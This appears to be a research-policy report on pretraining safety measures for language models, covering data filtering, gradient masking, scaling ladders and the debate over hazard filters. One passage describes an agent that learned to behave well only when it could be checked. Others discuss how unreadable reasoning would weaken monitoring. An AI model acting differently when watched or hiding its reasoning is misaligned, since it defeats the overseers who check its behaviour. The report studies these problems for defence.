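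Masking compares less favourably with filtering. The filters have negative penalties because the filtered models spent the same amount of training on fewer subjects and so learned the remaining ones better. On general knowledge, the masked model performed like an unfiltered model trained with 95% of the compute, and the weakly filtered model performed like one trained with 110%, a gap of about 14%. The gap would probably be smaller for a real hazard, which makes up a much smaller share of the training data than biology does of Wikipedia.

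The 38% penalty on related subjects may be a bigger problem. A developer that wanted to remove knowledge of biological weapons would usually want to keep medicine, and the weak filter preserved related knowledge much better. The team argues that masking still offers a better trade-off, because the masked model knew less biology at any level of related knowledge. It found a similar pattern when it removed articles on the military and warfare.

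Masking was about as hard to undo as filtering. The masked and strictly filtered models each had to train on 92 million tokens of biology text to predict it as well as the unfiltered model did, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method for finished models, needed only 13 million. In a separate comparison of models matched on general knowledge, the masked model at first recovered faster than the weakly filtered one, which the team takes as a sign that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

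These results measure how well small models predict text, and the models were too weak for useful tests of dangerous skills. The experiments also used simple transformers rather than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their modules and are common among recent large models. Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and expect that a masked model could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, as filtered models can.

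Unlike a filter, masking lets the developer decide after the run whether to remove the knowledge. The developer could keep the complete model for trusted biologists and give everyone else the version without the reserved weights. In the main Wikipedia test, however, the complete model was also poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. With more reserved weights and looser masking, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. A developer that wants two useful versions therefore has to choose suitable settings before the run. It also has to protect the complete model from theft.

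### Architectures that are easier to interpret

A developer may also choose an architecture so that people can see what the model is doing. In an ordinary transformer, most units connect to every unit in the next layer, which makes it hard to trace how the model reached an answer. In 2025, OpenAI published work on weight-sparse transformers, which keep most of their weights at zero so that each unit has only a few connections. Researchers could trace the connections involved in simple tasks, but the models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability. This is partly because current chips are built for dense arrays of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. At the lower figure, matching a $480 million run would cost $48 billion.

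Cloud and colleagues argue that developers may not need to understand the whole model if they can control the few parts most relevant to safety. In one experiment, they routed the token "California" to a single position in the internal state of a model with 303 million weights. Related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" became associated with the same position, and the team could make the model write about California by raising the value at that position. They suggest a developer could use a similar signal to detect when a model draws on a restricted subject.

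They also used routing to separate behaviours in a simple game where an agent walks to either a diamond or a ghost. The team wanted it to choose diamonds but could check its choice only some of the time, and the agent could detect when a check was possible. Trained with ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts when someone could check and to walk to nearby ghosts otherwise. With routing, one module learned to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts, so the team could use only the diamond module. With 5% oversight, this worked about as well as the other methods did with 30%. The result is encouraging for monitoring, but deleting a module works only if the rest of the system can still act sensibly, and a general-purpose agent's behaviours may not separate so cleanly into modules.

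### Readable and unreadable reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of deception or sabotage. A developer could instead let the model reason by feeding its internal state, a long list of numbers that people cannot read, back into itself.

This is attractive because an internal state can carry much more information than a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token conveys at most about 17 bits. A state of 10,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times as many. This is an upper limit, and a model might use little of the extra capacity.

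Unreadable reasoning can also slow training. In ordinary pretraining, the program can process all of a passage's tokens in parallel because it already has the whole passage. If each step depends on the internal state from the step before, the program has to process the tokens in order. A developer that wants unreadable reasoning in pretraining therefore has to design its training code for it, but a developer that adds it in post-training can decide later.

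Models' reasoning may become less readable even if developers don't choose that. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that monitoring written reasoning may become less effective as advanced models do more computation without showing it. This is a forecast, and he doesn't estimate how much less capable a model would be if its developer kept its reasoning readable. To find out, a developer would have to train comparable models with and without readable reasoning. Readable reasoning is also an imperfect safeguard, because the text may leave out or misrepresent what led to the answer.

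### Reviewing new methods before training

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay to its next run and a review of significant algorithmic advances. The review could catch such a problem early. Suppose Anthropic's researchers find a design that trains 10% faster but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. If the review happens before engineers have built the training and serving software around the design, Anthropic can reject it with little disruption. Rejecting it several months later would mean discarding that software work or postponing the run.

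It is unclear which advances Anthropic counts as significant or what result would lead it to reject one. Outsiders will also find the reviews hard to check, since Mathur reports that the company plans to move more of its research into secure computing environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. They might be able to judge the reviews without making the methods public. Amodei also wants a law requiring developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a new frontier model.

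OpenAI has made a related proposal but has not described the same practice. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants industry-wide limits on capability, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two weeks earlier, lists safeguards including isolated environments for research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. These mostly control or test a model rather than help a developer choose its architecture. Google DeepMind's practice is unclear.

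OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to set common thresholds. Developers can measure perplexity as soon as pretraining ends and estimate it in advance from smaller models, so a limit based on it could apply before a run begins. But two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how easy they are to monitor. A developer that switched to unreadable reasoning might stay within the limit while losing much of its ability to monitor the model, so it would need a separate test of monitorability before approving the design.

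## What small training runs can show about large ones

The experiments described so far used models much smaller than the ones companies sell. A developer has to extrapolate from such experiments to predict whether a filter or a set of added documents will work in its next large run, because training the large model twice, with and without the measure, would double its biggest expense.

### How a scaling ladder works

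A scaling ladder is a series of training runs of the same design at increasing sizes, which researchers use to predict how a choice will work in a much larger run. They fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size of the large run. To judge a filter, they train models of each size with and without the filter and compare the two curves.

Researchers usually fit the curve to the loss, the average prediction error per token. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a common form, called a power law:

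$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E$$

$L$ is the loss and $C$ is the number of operations in the training run, roughly six per weight per token. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the run. The rest of the loss shrinks as $C$ grows, with $\alpha$ setting the rate and $A$ the scale. The developer finds $A$, $\alpha$ and $E$ by fitting the curve to its small runs.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.15, $E$ is 1.8 and the loss at $10^{20}$ operations is 2.6. Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss above $E$, so the predicted loss is 2.2 at $10^{22}$ operations, 2.0 at $10^{24}$ and 1.9 at $10^{26}$. At that point, an error of 0.1 in estimating $E$ would be as large as all the remaining improvement.

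To predict a test score, Magnusson and colleagues add a second, S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ set the range of the scores, $L_0$ is the loss at which accuracy changes fastest, and $k$ sets how sharply it changes. Any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score.

### Why loss can miss a dangerous skill

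The loss is an average over all the text, and hazardous material makes up so little of it that a filter's effect barely shows. If one token in 1,000 concerns hazardous biology and a filter raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5, the overall loss rises by only 0.0005. The developer can avoid this problem by measuring the loss on hazardous text separately, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine. But a model that predicts papers on a subject well may still be unable to do the work they describe.

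Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well loss on ordinary web text predicts the ranking of 18 reasoning models on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. The correlation between the ranking by loss and the ranking by test score was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Loss should work better within a single ladder, because these models came from six families and had different post-training. However, Patel and colleagues cite research in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in ability, and another study in which only a minority of the curves fitted to test scores extrapolated reliably.

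On hard tasks, small models often all score about as well as guessing, so their scores show no trend that could be extended to larger models. One remedy is to measure the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model starts choosing that answer. When Magnusson and colleagues did this for two programming tests, small-model results went from almost useless for comparing data sets to identifying the better one about 80% of the time. The same change did not help with two mathematics tests.

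Patel and colleagues instead gave each model an expert's written solution and measured how closely the model's predictions followed it at each step. Combining these measurements raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.81. For a dangerous skill, though, the expert's solution would be instructions for causing harm, so the developer would have to guard it closely.

Behaviour is harder to extrapolate than knowledge. A small model may never deceive anyone because it cannot plan a deception, whatever text it has trained on. The absence of deception would then be no evidence about how a larger model trained on the same text would behave.

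### How well small runs rank data sets

A developer often needs to know only which of two data sets is better, which is easier than predicting an exact score. To test whether small models can show this, Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 data sets that differed in their sources, filters and removal of duplicates. They then compared how the small models ranked the data sets with the ranking at 1 billion weights, based on the average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

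Results from models with 150 million weights correctly predicted which of two data sets would be better for a larger model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 25 data sets, that left about 60 of the 300 possible pairs ranked wrongly. None of the eight methods tested for fitting curves to results from several model sizes gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the data sets at one small size.

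For a developer testing a hazard filter, small runs would probably predict the better data set less than 80% of the time. Many of the 300 pairs in *DataDecide* were very different data sets, whereas filtered and unfiltered versions of one data set are nearly the same, so the difference between their scores can be smaller than the random variation between runs. In *DataDecide*, repeated runs on the same data had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the score on a broad academic test by 1.7 points, based on one filtered and one unfiltered model. If such models' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the team would have needed about 11 of each for the difference to be twice its standard error.

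The learning rate can also change how data sets rank. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 data sets using models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. In one case, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of a data set and a version of it with more duplicates removed. A developer that tests a filter at one fixed learning rate may therefore partly be measuring which data set suits that rate.

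Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a very low learning rate. This worked because the effect of small adjustments depends mostly on whether the text moves the model in a useful direction, while large adjustments bring in other effects that vary between data sets. With a rate 30 times lower than usual, the ranking of data sets from a model with 125 million weights had a correlation of more than 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned models with 1 billion weights. This is encouraging, and the method requires almost no extra computation. But the study ranked data sets by how well they taught models to predict general text, so the result may not hold for a narrow hazard.

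The better choice of training data sometimes changes with model size. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. The quality filters removed foreign-language, repetitive or badly written pages and kept between 2% and 50% of the text. With 15 million weights, the model trained on raw text seemed unlikely ever to catch up with most of those trained on filtered text. With 330 million weights or more, it overtook all five after enough passes over the data.

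A developer that tested only the smallest model would have reached the wrong conclusion about the larger ones. With hazard filters, removing harmless text by mistake could harm a large run more than small runs suggest. Today's models may still be well below the scale where this happens. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, raw text could become the best choice at about $10^{30}$ operations, and hazard filters remove a much smaller share of the data than quality filters do.

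### The gap in computing power

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

In September 2025, the largest published estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, was about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, some 22,000 times more. No such estimate appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, which may have used even more. The table compares the largest models in several safety experiments with Epoch's figure. The token counts for the two experiments on medicine assume 20 tokens per weight, the usual ratio for the training method they followed.

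| Experiment | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Operations in the large run, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology document filter | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 22,000 |
| Added documents about AI behaviour | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 22,000 |
| Rewritten web text and refusals | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | $6.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 82,000 |
| Medical token filter | 1.8 billion | 36 billion | $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ | 1.3 million |
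| Extra updates against medical text | 1.0 billion | 21 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ | 3.9 million |

Researchers have mostly tested their predictions over much smaller increases in compute. *DataDecide* goes from 150 million to 1 billion weights, a 44-fold increase. Patel and colleagues used earlier results to predict test scores later in training, over an 18-fold increase.

A well-funded developer could narrow the gap considerably. Suppose it trains models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 billion weights on 80 tokens per weight, about the same ratio as in *Deep Ignorance*. It trains each size with and without a filter, and repeats every run three times to measure random variation:

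$$2 \times 3 \times 6 \times 80 \times (1^2 + 3^2 + 10^2 + 30^2) \times 10^{18} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

This is 0.6% of a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* runs and $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $4 million. The planned run would still be almost 1,200 times larger than the biggest test run, instead of 22,000 times.

Such a ladder is expensive for a non-profit laboratory. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, another group that studies pretraining, have wanted to work out scaling laws for filtering but lacked the computing power. The closest public results come from smaller models or from harmless skills that stand in for dangerous ones.

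### Filtered models fall further behind as they grow

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the effect of filtering grew with model size, up to the 7,000-fold loss of compute from token removal and the 30-fold loss from document filtering. The reason is that filtered models improved more slowly at predicting medical text as compute increased. Suppose the loss on medical text falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$ without the filter and $C^{-\beta}$ with it, where $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. The filter's effect, measured as lost compute, then grows with the size of the run:

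$$\text{slowdown} \propto C^{\,1 - \beta/\alpha}$$

If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, a hundred times more compute makes the slowdown ten times larger.

The slowdown measures how far a filtered model is behind an unfiltered one of the same size. It does not mean that larger filtered models know less than smaller ones. If the slowdown stopped growing at 7,000, a filtered model trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations would match an unfiltered one trained with $7 \times 10^{22}$ on the removed subject. That is about three times the compute used to train the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*, which already had some sensitive knowledge of biology. At a slowdown of 30, the equivalent would be $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations, nearly half of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. These figures overstate the filtered model's knowledge if the slowdown keeps growing, but they show why a developer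 should also test what the model can do.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, offer the closest thing to a scaling law for filtering. They withheld particular skills from models trained on chess games, molecular formulas, web text and other data. In chess, the skill was getting out of check. The models still received players' replies to checks as input, but were not trained to predict a chosen share of them.

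They compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else. If a model trains on a fraction $f$ of the examples of a skill, its odds of making a legal reply to check, relative to those of a model that trained on all of them, are:

$$\frac{\text{odds}(f)}{\text{odds}(1)} = \frac{f + \tau}{1 + \tau}$$

$\tau$ measures how much a model learns of the skill from the rest of the data, compared with the skill's own examples. As the chess models improved, $\tau$ fell from about 0.15 to 0.015. For a model trained on none of those examples, the ratio therefore fell from 13% to 1.5%. The filtered models fell further behind, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

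The formula also suggests that a filter missing 10% of the examples cannot reduce the odds to less than a tenth of the unfiltered model's, because the ratio approaches $f$ as $\tau$ approaches zero. For a strong model, the documents a filter misses would then matter more than anything the model can work out from the rest of the data.

Marosi and Antal also found that small models predicted the effect in larger ones well. They used web-text models of 60 million to 1 billion weights to predict how much further a model with 7 billion weights would have to improve on other text before it learned six partly withheld skills. The average error was 0.058 in loss. But each prediction starts from the results of a large model that trained on all the examples of the skill. A developer would have to take those results from a similar unfiltered model, perhaps an earlier one, or extrapolate them as well.

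The formula is also less general than the chess results suggest. It worked without adjustment for chess and for country capitals in a model with 7 billion weights, but it was much less accurate for several other skills until the researchers fitted its parameters to each.

### What a model can learn from the remaining text

A model may be able to work out part of what a filter removed. To test this, Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which no check ever occurs. They then showed the models the position after the first check in other games. Among the legal replies, the models ranked the move the player made highest in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games.

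They were less good at recognising which moves were legal. In one test, the researchers paired positions and compared the same two moves in both, with one move legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. The smallest model, with 9.7 million weights, preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs, and one with 163 million weights did so in 78%. Models trained on all games did so in 93% to 97%. This ability grew with model size even though the training data contained no examples.

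Chess has strict rules that apply in every position, so a model may learn more about check from the remaining games than it would about weapons from ordinary biology text. But there is similar evidence from ordinary text. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short phrases in English documents. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with shuffled words to the training data. A model with 330 million weights eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the shuffled pages, while one with 15 million did worse. Larger models may likewise learn more from the fragments of hazardous text that a filter leaves behind.

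Some studies test whether models can combine facts from separate training documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model inferred from scattered hints that an unnamed city was Paris, then used this to answer other questions. Models trained on the results of single coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o could use facts about fictional chatbots, learned earlier in training, to work out which chatbot had written a piece of text. The smaller GPT-4o mini could not. This is consistent with the ability growing with model size, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

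*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) reached a less worrying conclusion. All the models in that study had trouble combining facts learned in training, even when the facts appeared next to each other, but easily combined facts given in the prompt. These three studies used models that are now at least two years old, and current models can probably make more of these inferences. But inferring a city from hints is much easier than reconstructing a laboratory method whose key steps are missing.

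### Restoring a skill takes a smaller share of training

Filtered models fall further behind as they improve, but they can also catch up with less extra training. Marosi and Antal gave a 7-billion-parameter model the withheld capitals at different points in its training. When it received them at the last point, it reached the target score with 1.8% of the tokens that a new model needed, and a second model needed 1.1%. When the models received the capitals much earlier, neither reached the target during the experiment.

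To check whether better models simply learned everything faster, the researchers also taught the first model a scrambled list that matched countries with the wrong capitals. Starting from the last point, the model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn this list as the real one. It had apparently learned enough about the countries from other text to make the real list easier to learn.

The same thing happened with Rust, a programming language. A filter removed 97% of the Rust documents from the training data of a model with 7 billion weights. At first, 18% of the programs it wrote compiled, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered data. After further training on unfiltered data, equal to 13% of its original training, the figures were 37% and 41%.

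Glarou and Jaggi measured how much training on medical papers it took to restore knowledge that had been filtered out. With filtering alone, their model with 113 million weights needed 130,000 tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model. Their model with 1 billion weights needed 100,000, although it had originally trained on about nine times as many tokens. The requirement fell from about 0.006% of the original training tokens to 0.0005%.

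The researchers' extra updates against medical text became more useful as the models grew, multiplying the number of tokens needed by 3 in the smallest model, 4 and 14 in the next two, and 20 in the largest. The researchers caution that the trend may not hold for larger models or for real hazards. They trained only one model of each kind and used different settings for the largest, so some of the increase may have causes other than size.

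### Added text and masking

There is much less evidence about how the effects of other pretraining-stage interventions change with model size. Shilov and colleagues found that leakage under selective gradient masking fell as models grew, but they tested this trend only in very small models trained on English and Spanish stories. Their main test, on Wikipedia, used a single larger size, so it cannot show whether the trend continued.

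Korbak, Maini, Tice and their colleagues tested the effects of adding text to training data, using models with 124 million, 1.7 billion and 6.9 billion weights respectively. Together, their results cannot show how those effects change with model size, because each team added different text and measured a different behaviour. Meta added mathematics questions late in training, but they barely helped its largest model, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating from small models.

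A developer could afford to build such a ladder, but finding a test that works at every size would be harder. Tice and colleagues' ordinary base model already scored close to chance on their questions, so smaller models might show no difference, while the same questions are too easy for frontier models.

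## Tests at frontier scale

Developers can use small runs to predict how a safety measure will work in a large run, but they can confirm the prediction only with a large run. They rarely start one, and even a finished run provides little evidence about the safety measures used in it.

### How often developers train a new base

A developer can give an old base model more training and release the result under a new name, so a new name does not always mean a new base model. More training is enough to add knowledge or change behaviour, but filtering out hazardous knowledge requires a new base model.

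The Chinese developer Moonshot AI appears to have both reused an existing base model and trained a new one. It released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, in July 2025, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training K2's base on 15 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. The model described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) came out in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, so it almost certainly needed a new base.

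A researcher whose filter was not ready for K2 would therefore have had to wait about a year for another chance to use it. Someone with safety-related text to add could have done so sooner, during K2.5 training.

OpenAI has published more about its base models than most closed developers have. In November 2026, its chief scientist charted their log-perplexity, the average prediction error per token, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes, the chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. It covers 13 models in about four years, so if each had its own base, OpenAI trained a new one about every four months. The real interval is probably longer, because some points may represent further training of an older base.

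The scores give some idea of when the large changes came. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (by the blogger thezvi) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were released almost three years apart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. At those rates, it fell by 0.07 in the three years before February and by 0.12 in the nine months after it.

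This suggests that OpenAI trained at least one much better base in 2026. It doesn't show how many it trained before then, because a developer may train a new base to be cheaper to run instead of better at prediction. The scores also come from a fairly small set of OpenAI's own code, and thezvi reports a concern that the sudden change is partly an artefact of the measurement.

An outside estimate from November 2025 fits the slow period. In *TPUv7*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) claim that OpenAI had completed no successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. That would be a gap of 18 months. The qualifier "broadly deployed" matters because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in that period as a research preview.

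Long gaps occur partly because pretraining competes with other work for chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a trade-off between pretraining, post-training and serving customers that did not favour pretraining for about a year. Companies also lacked enough chips in one place to train a much larger model efficiently.

Anthropic's dates suggest an interval between pretraining runs closer to Moonshot's. It had Mythos-class models by February 2026 and planned to start pretraining its next model in November, but the start was later delayed to January. If it started no other frontier base model in between, the two runs would have begun more than nine months apart under the original plan, or more than 11 with the delay. But Anthropic released several other models during 2026, and some of them may have used new base models.

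Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both. However, the delay also appears in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus refers to "a new frontier base model", which makes clear that Anthropic is not just giving an old base more training.

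On this evidence, a developer probably trains a new frontier base model one to three times a year, with occasional longer gaps. Each new base model is one chance to test a filter at full scale.

### Why one finished run proves little

A developer could test a filter at full size by training a second model without it, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the cost of training two versions of a frontier model as prohibitive. For the 100-day run in the earlier example, an unfiltered copy would cost another $480 million and occupy the cluster for another 100 days. With only one model of each kind, the developer still couldn't tell how much of the difference between them came from chance.

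Without a second run, the developer can compare the new model with its predecessor. Suppose the previous model, trained without a filter, answered 60% of a set of questions on hazardous biology correctly, and the new one, trained with a filter, answers 65% correctly. The filter may have had no effect, or the new model might have scored 80% without it. The developer can use smaller unfiltered models to estimate what the new model would have scored without the filter. But if that estimate is 80%, give or take 10 points, the filter could have lowered the score by anything from 5 to 25 points.

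Other choices change between models too. Mathur's account of Anthropic's preparations for its January run mentions better pretraining data, better reinforcement learning environments and reviews of new algorithms. If the resulting model deceives its testers less often, Anthropic won't know from that model alone which change helped. It would need to know this to decide which measures to keep for the following run, especially if some are expensive.

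Post-training can also hide the effect of a filter. An assistant that refuses a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it, so the refusal is not evidence that the filter worked. The developer has to test the base model or a version without refusal training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Loss on hazardous text would therefore help separate the filter's effect from that of later training, but it would not measure skills that the model develops only during reinforcement learning.

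Outsiders have even less information, because developers publish so little. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says labs rarely share even their overall loss. A researcher interviewed for Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) says companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic avoid revealing pretraining details because of competition and copyright risks. She thinks they have the resources to filter their data, but that nobody outside can know whether they actually filter it.

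### Getting a comparison from a single run

A new training method called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) might eventually supply the missing comparison. AE Studio developed it with Anthropic. Like selective gradient masking, GRAM confines what a model learns about a hazardous subject to weights that the developer can delete.

GRAM adds extra units to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each subject. The researchers tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. They could keep or delete each module separately, so one training run produced $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model.

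Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the difference between keeping and deleting the module grew with model size. If this held at frontier scale, a developer could run the same tests on versions of a model with and without a virology module, and both would have had the same training in everything else.

The version with all its modules might still differ from an ordinary unfiltered model. When Shilov and colleagues masked biology, their complete model was also poor at the subject, so comparing against such a model would understate the method's effect. The GRAM experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can do harmful work. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models and is unsure whether it ever will.

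### Filters in commercial models

OpenAI has used a hazard filter in at least two released models, GPT-4o and the open-weight gpt-oss, which came out in August 2025. According to the gpt-oss model card, quoted in Fortune, OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing filters from GPT-4o. Those filters covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

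GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so its filters were at least 15 months old when OpenAI released gpt-oss. This is good evidence that reusing a filter can save a developer most of the preparation time. The filters' age is also a reason to ask whether OpenAI had updated its list of hazards. The statement establishes that OpenAI filtered its data, but it gives no results for a model trained without the filters, so we can't tell from it whether they worked.

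The case of Claude Opus 4 is less certain. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. O'Brien and colleagues quote the company's explanation that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make such weapons. According to an online commenter, Anthropic had filtered the training data to keep the model below this threshold, but the model did not end up conclusively below it.

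Anthropic's statement supports the second half of this claim, but it doesn't confirm that Anthropic filtered the data or did so for this reason. Even if the whole claim is right, the result is weak evidence against filtering. "Could not rule out" describes uncertainty about the model's abilities, which could remain even if a filter removed a lot of hazardous knowledge. To judge the filter, one would need to know how an unfiltered Opus 4 would have scored.

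The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the data and reinforcement-learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-weight class. In results Moonshot published, the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures.

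The fall of 9.5 points looks small partly because the unfiltered version scored close to the maximum. The share of the test that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. However, the filtered model still beat its predecessor, so filtering removed only part of the new model's gain. Nobody has independently verified the figures.

The comparison probably provides little evidence about filtering the main pretraining data. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed the material from midtraining and reinforcement learning. If both versions started from the same base model, that would explain how Moonshot could afford to train two, but both would already have learned whatever the main data contained about hacking. Because Moonshot changed two stages at once, the scores also don't show how much each change contributed.

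### Wei's case against filtering

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company did not think filtering was the right way to prevent chemical and biological weapons misuse. His explanation is the most detailed public account of a frontier developer deciding against filtering.

Wei accepts that a model ignorant of a dangerous subject would be safer if users bypassed its refusals or thieves stole its weights. But Anthropic found that removing only text directly about weapons had a fairly small effect on the model's abilities, and broader filters had mixed results. Wei thinks more research could have improved the broader filters, but that an effective one would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model became much less useful for science.

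He also expects filtering to become less effective as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic also tried filtering data related to this ability, but did not think the result gave enough assurance against misuse. It prefers Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both requests and answers and are easier to update.

Wei limits his conclusion to these weapons. He does not rule out filtering subjects with few legitimate uses, or research papers on how developers control AI systems.

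His account fits Anthropic's published experiment better than it may seem. The filter Chen and colleagues chose reduced the model's margin over random guessing by about a third, without significantly harming most other skills. A researcher could reasonably call that a promising result for a first filter, while someone responsible for preventing misuse could call it a small effect.

### O'Brien's reply

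Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* work, welcomed Wei's account but thought it left out too much to settle the question. He asked how far dangerous abilities had fallen compared with harmless knowledge of related subjects, and whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages. He also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless text on similar subjects, which in his own experiments had prevented most of the damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

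He also asked whether Anthropic had tested its models with textbook questions or with long practical tasks designed by experts. A filter could do well on one and badly on the other. He also asked whether Anthropic had trained the filtered models that Wei seemed to describe or had extrapolated from simpler experiments.

These are fair questions, because parts of Wei's argument are forecasts. He reports what Anthropic found about narrow filters, but he expects tools to make the problem worse and thinks an effective filter would probably have to be very broad. Anthropic's staff may have good unpublished reasons for both views, but outsiders can't tell how strong those reasons are.

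O'Brien also doubts that most users would miss the knowledge a broad filter removes, and a developer could give the few who need it a separate version of the model. He considers filtering more important for open-weight models, whose users can remove the other safeguards.

Another participant in the discussion made a stronger version of the argument about tools. Even if a filter works perfectly, the developer still needs a safeguard, such as monitoring or refusal training, if the model can find the missing information on the web. If that safeguard stops the model from using the information, the participant argued, the filter is unnecessary.

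The conclusion follows only if the other safeguard is completely reliable. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests, and filtering the training data leaves the model unable to help with half of those. Together they let through 0.5% of dangerous requests. If someone steals the weights, the classifier is gone but the effect of filtering remains. A thief can give the stolen model a search tool, but the model must then find and understand information that an unfiltered model already has.

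O'Brien's view of tools has since moved closer to Wei's. *Deep Ignorance* suggested that a filtered model with a search tool would add little for an attacker who could use the same tool. In late 2026, O'Brien wrote that this view reflected the chatbots of 2025. He noted that he can write code himself, but agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him a great deal. He now thinks that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and that aggressive filtering may work only for a time.

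This leaves less disagreement than at first. Neither man thinks filtering alone is enough against a well-equipped attacker. They still seem to differ over how precise a filter can be, and so how much useful science a developer would have to give up to make its model safer.

### What data could settle it

A developer could settle much of this by testing filtered and unfiltered models both with and without tools. The scores below are invented to show how the results might differ. Each score is the share of a set of hazardous tasks that a model completes.

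| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60% | 80% |
| Filtered, if tools replace the missing knowledge | 35% | 78% |
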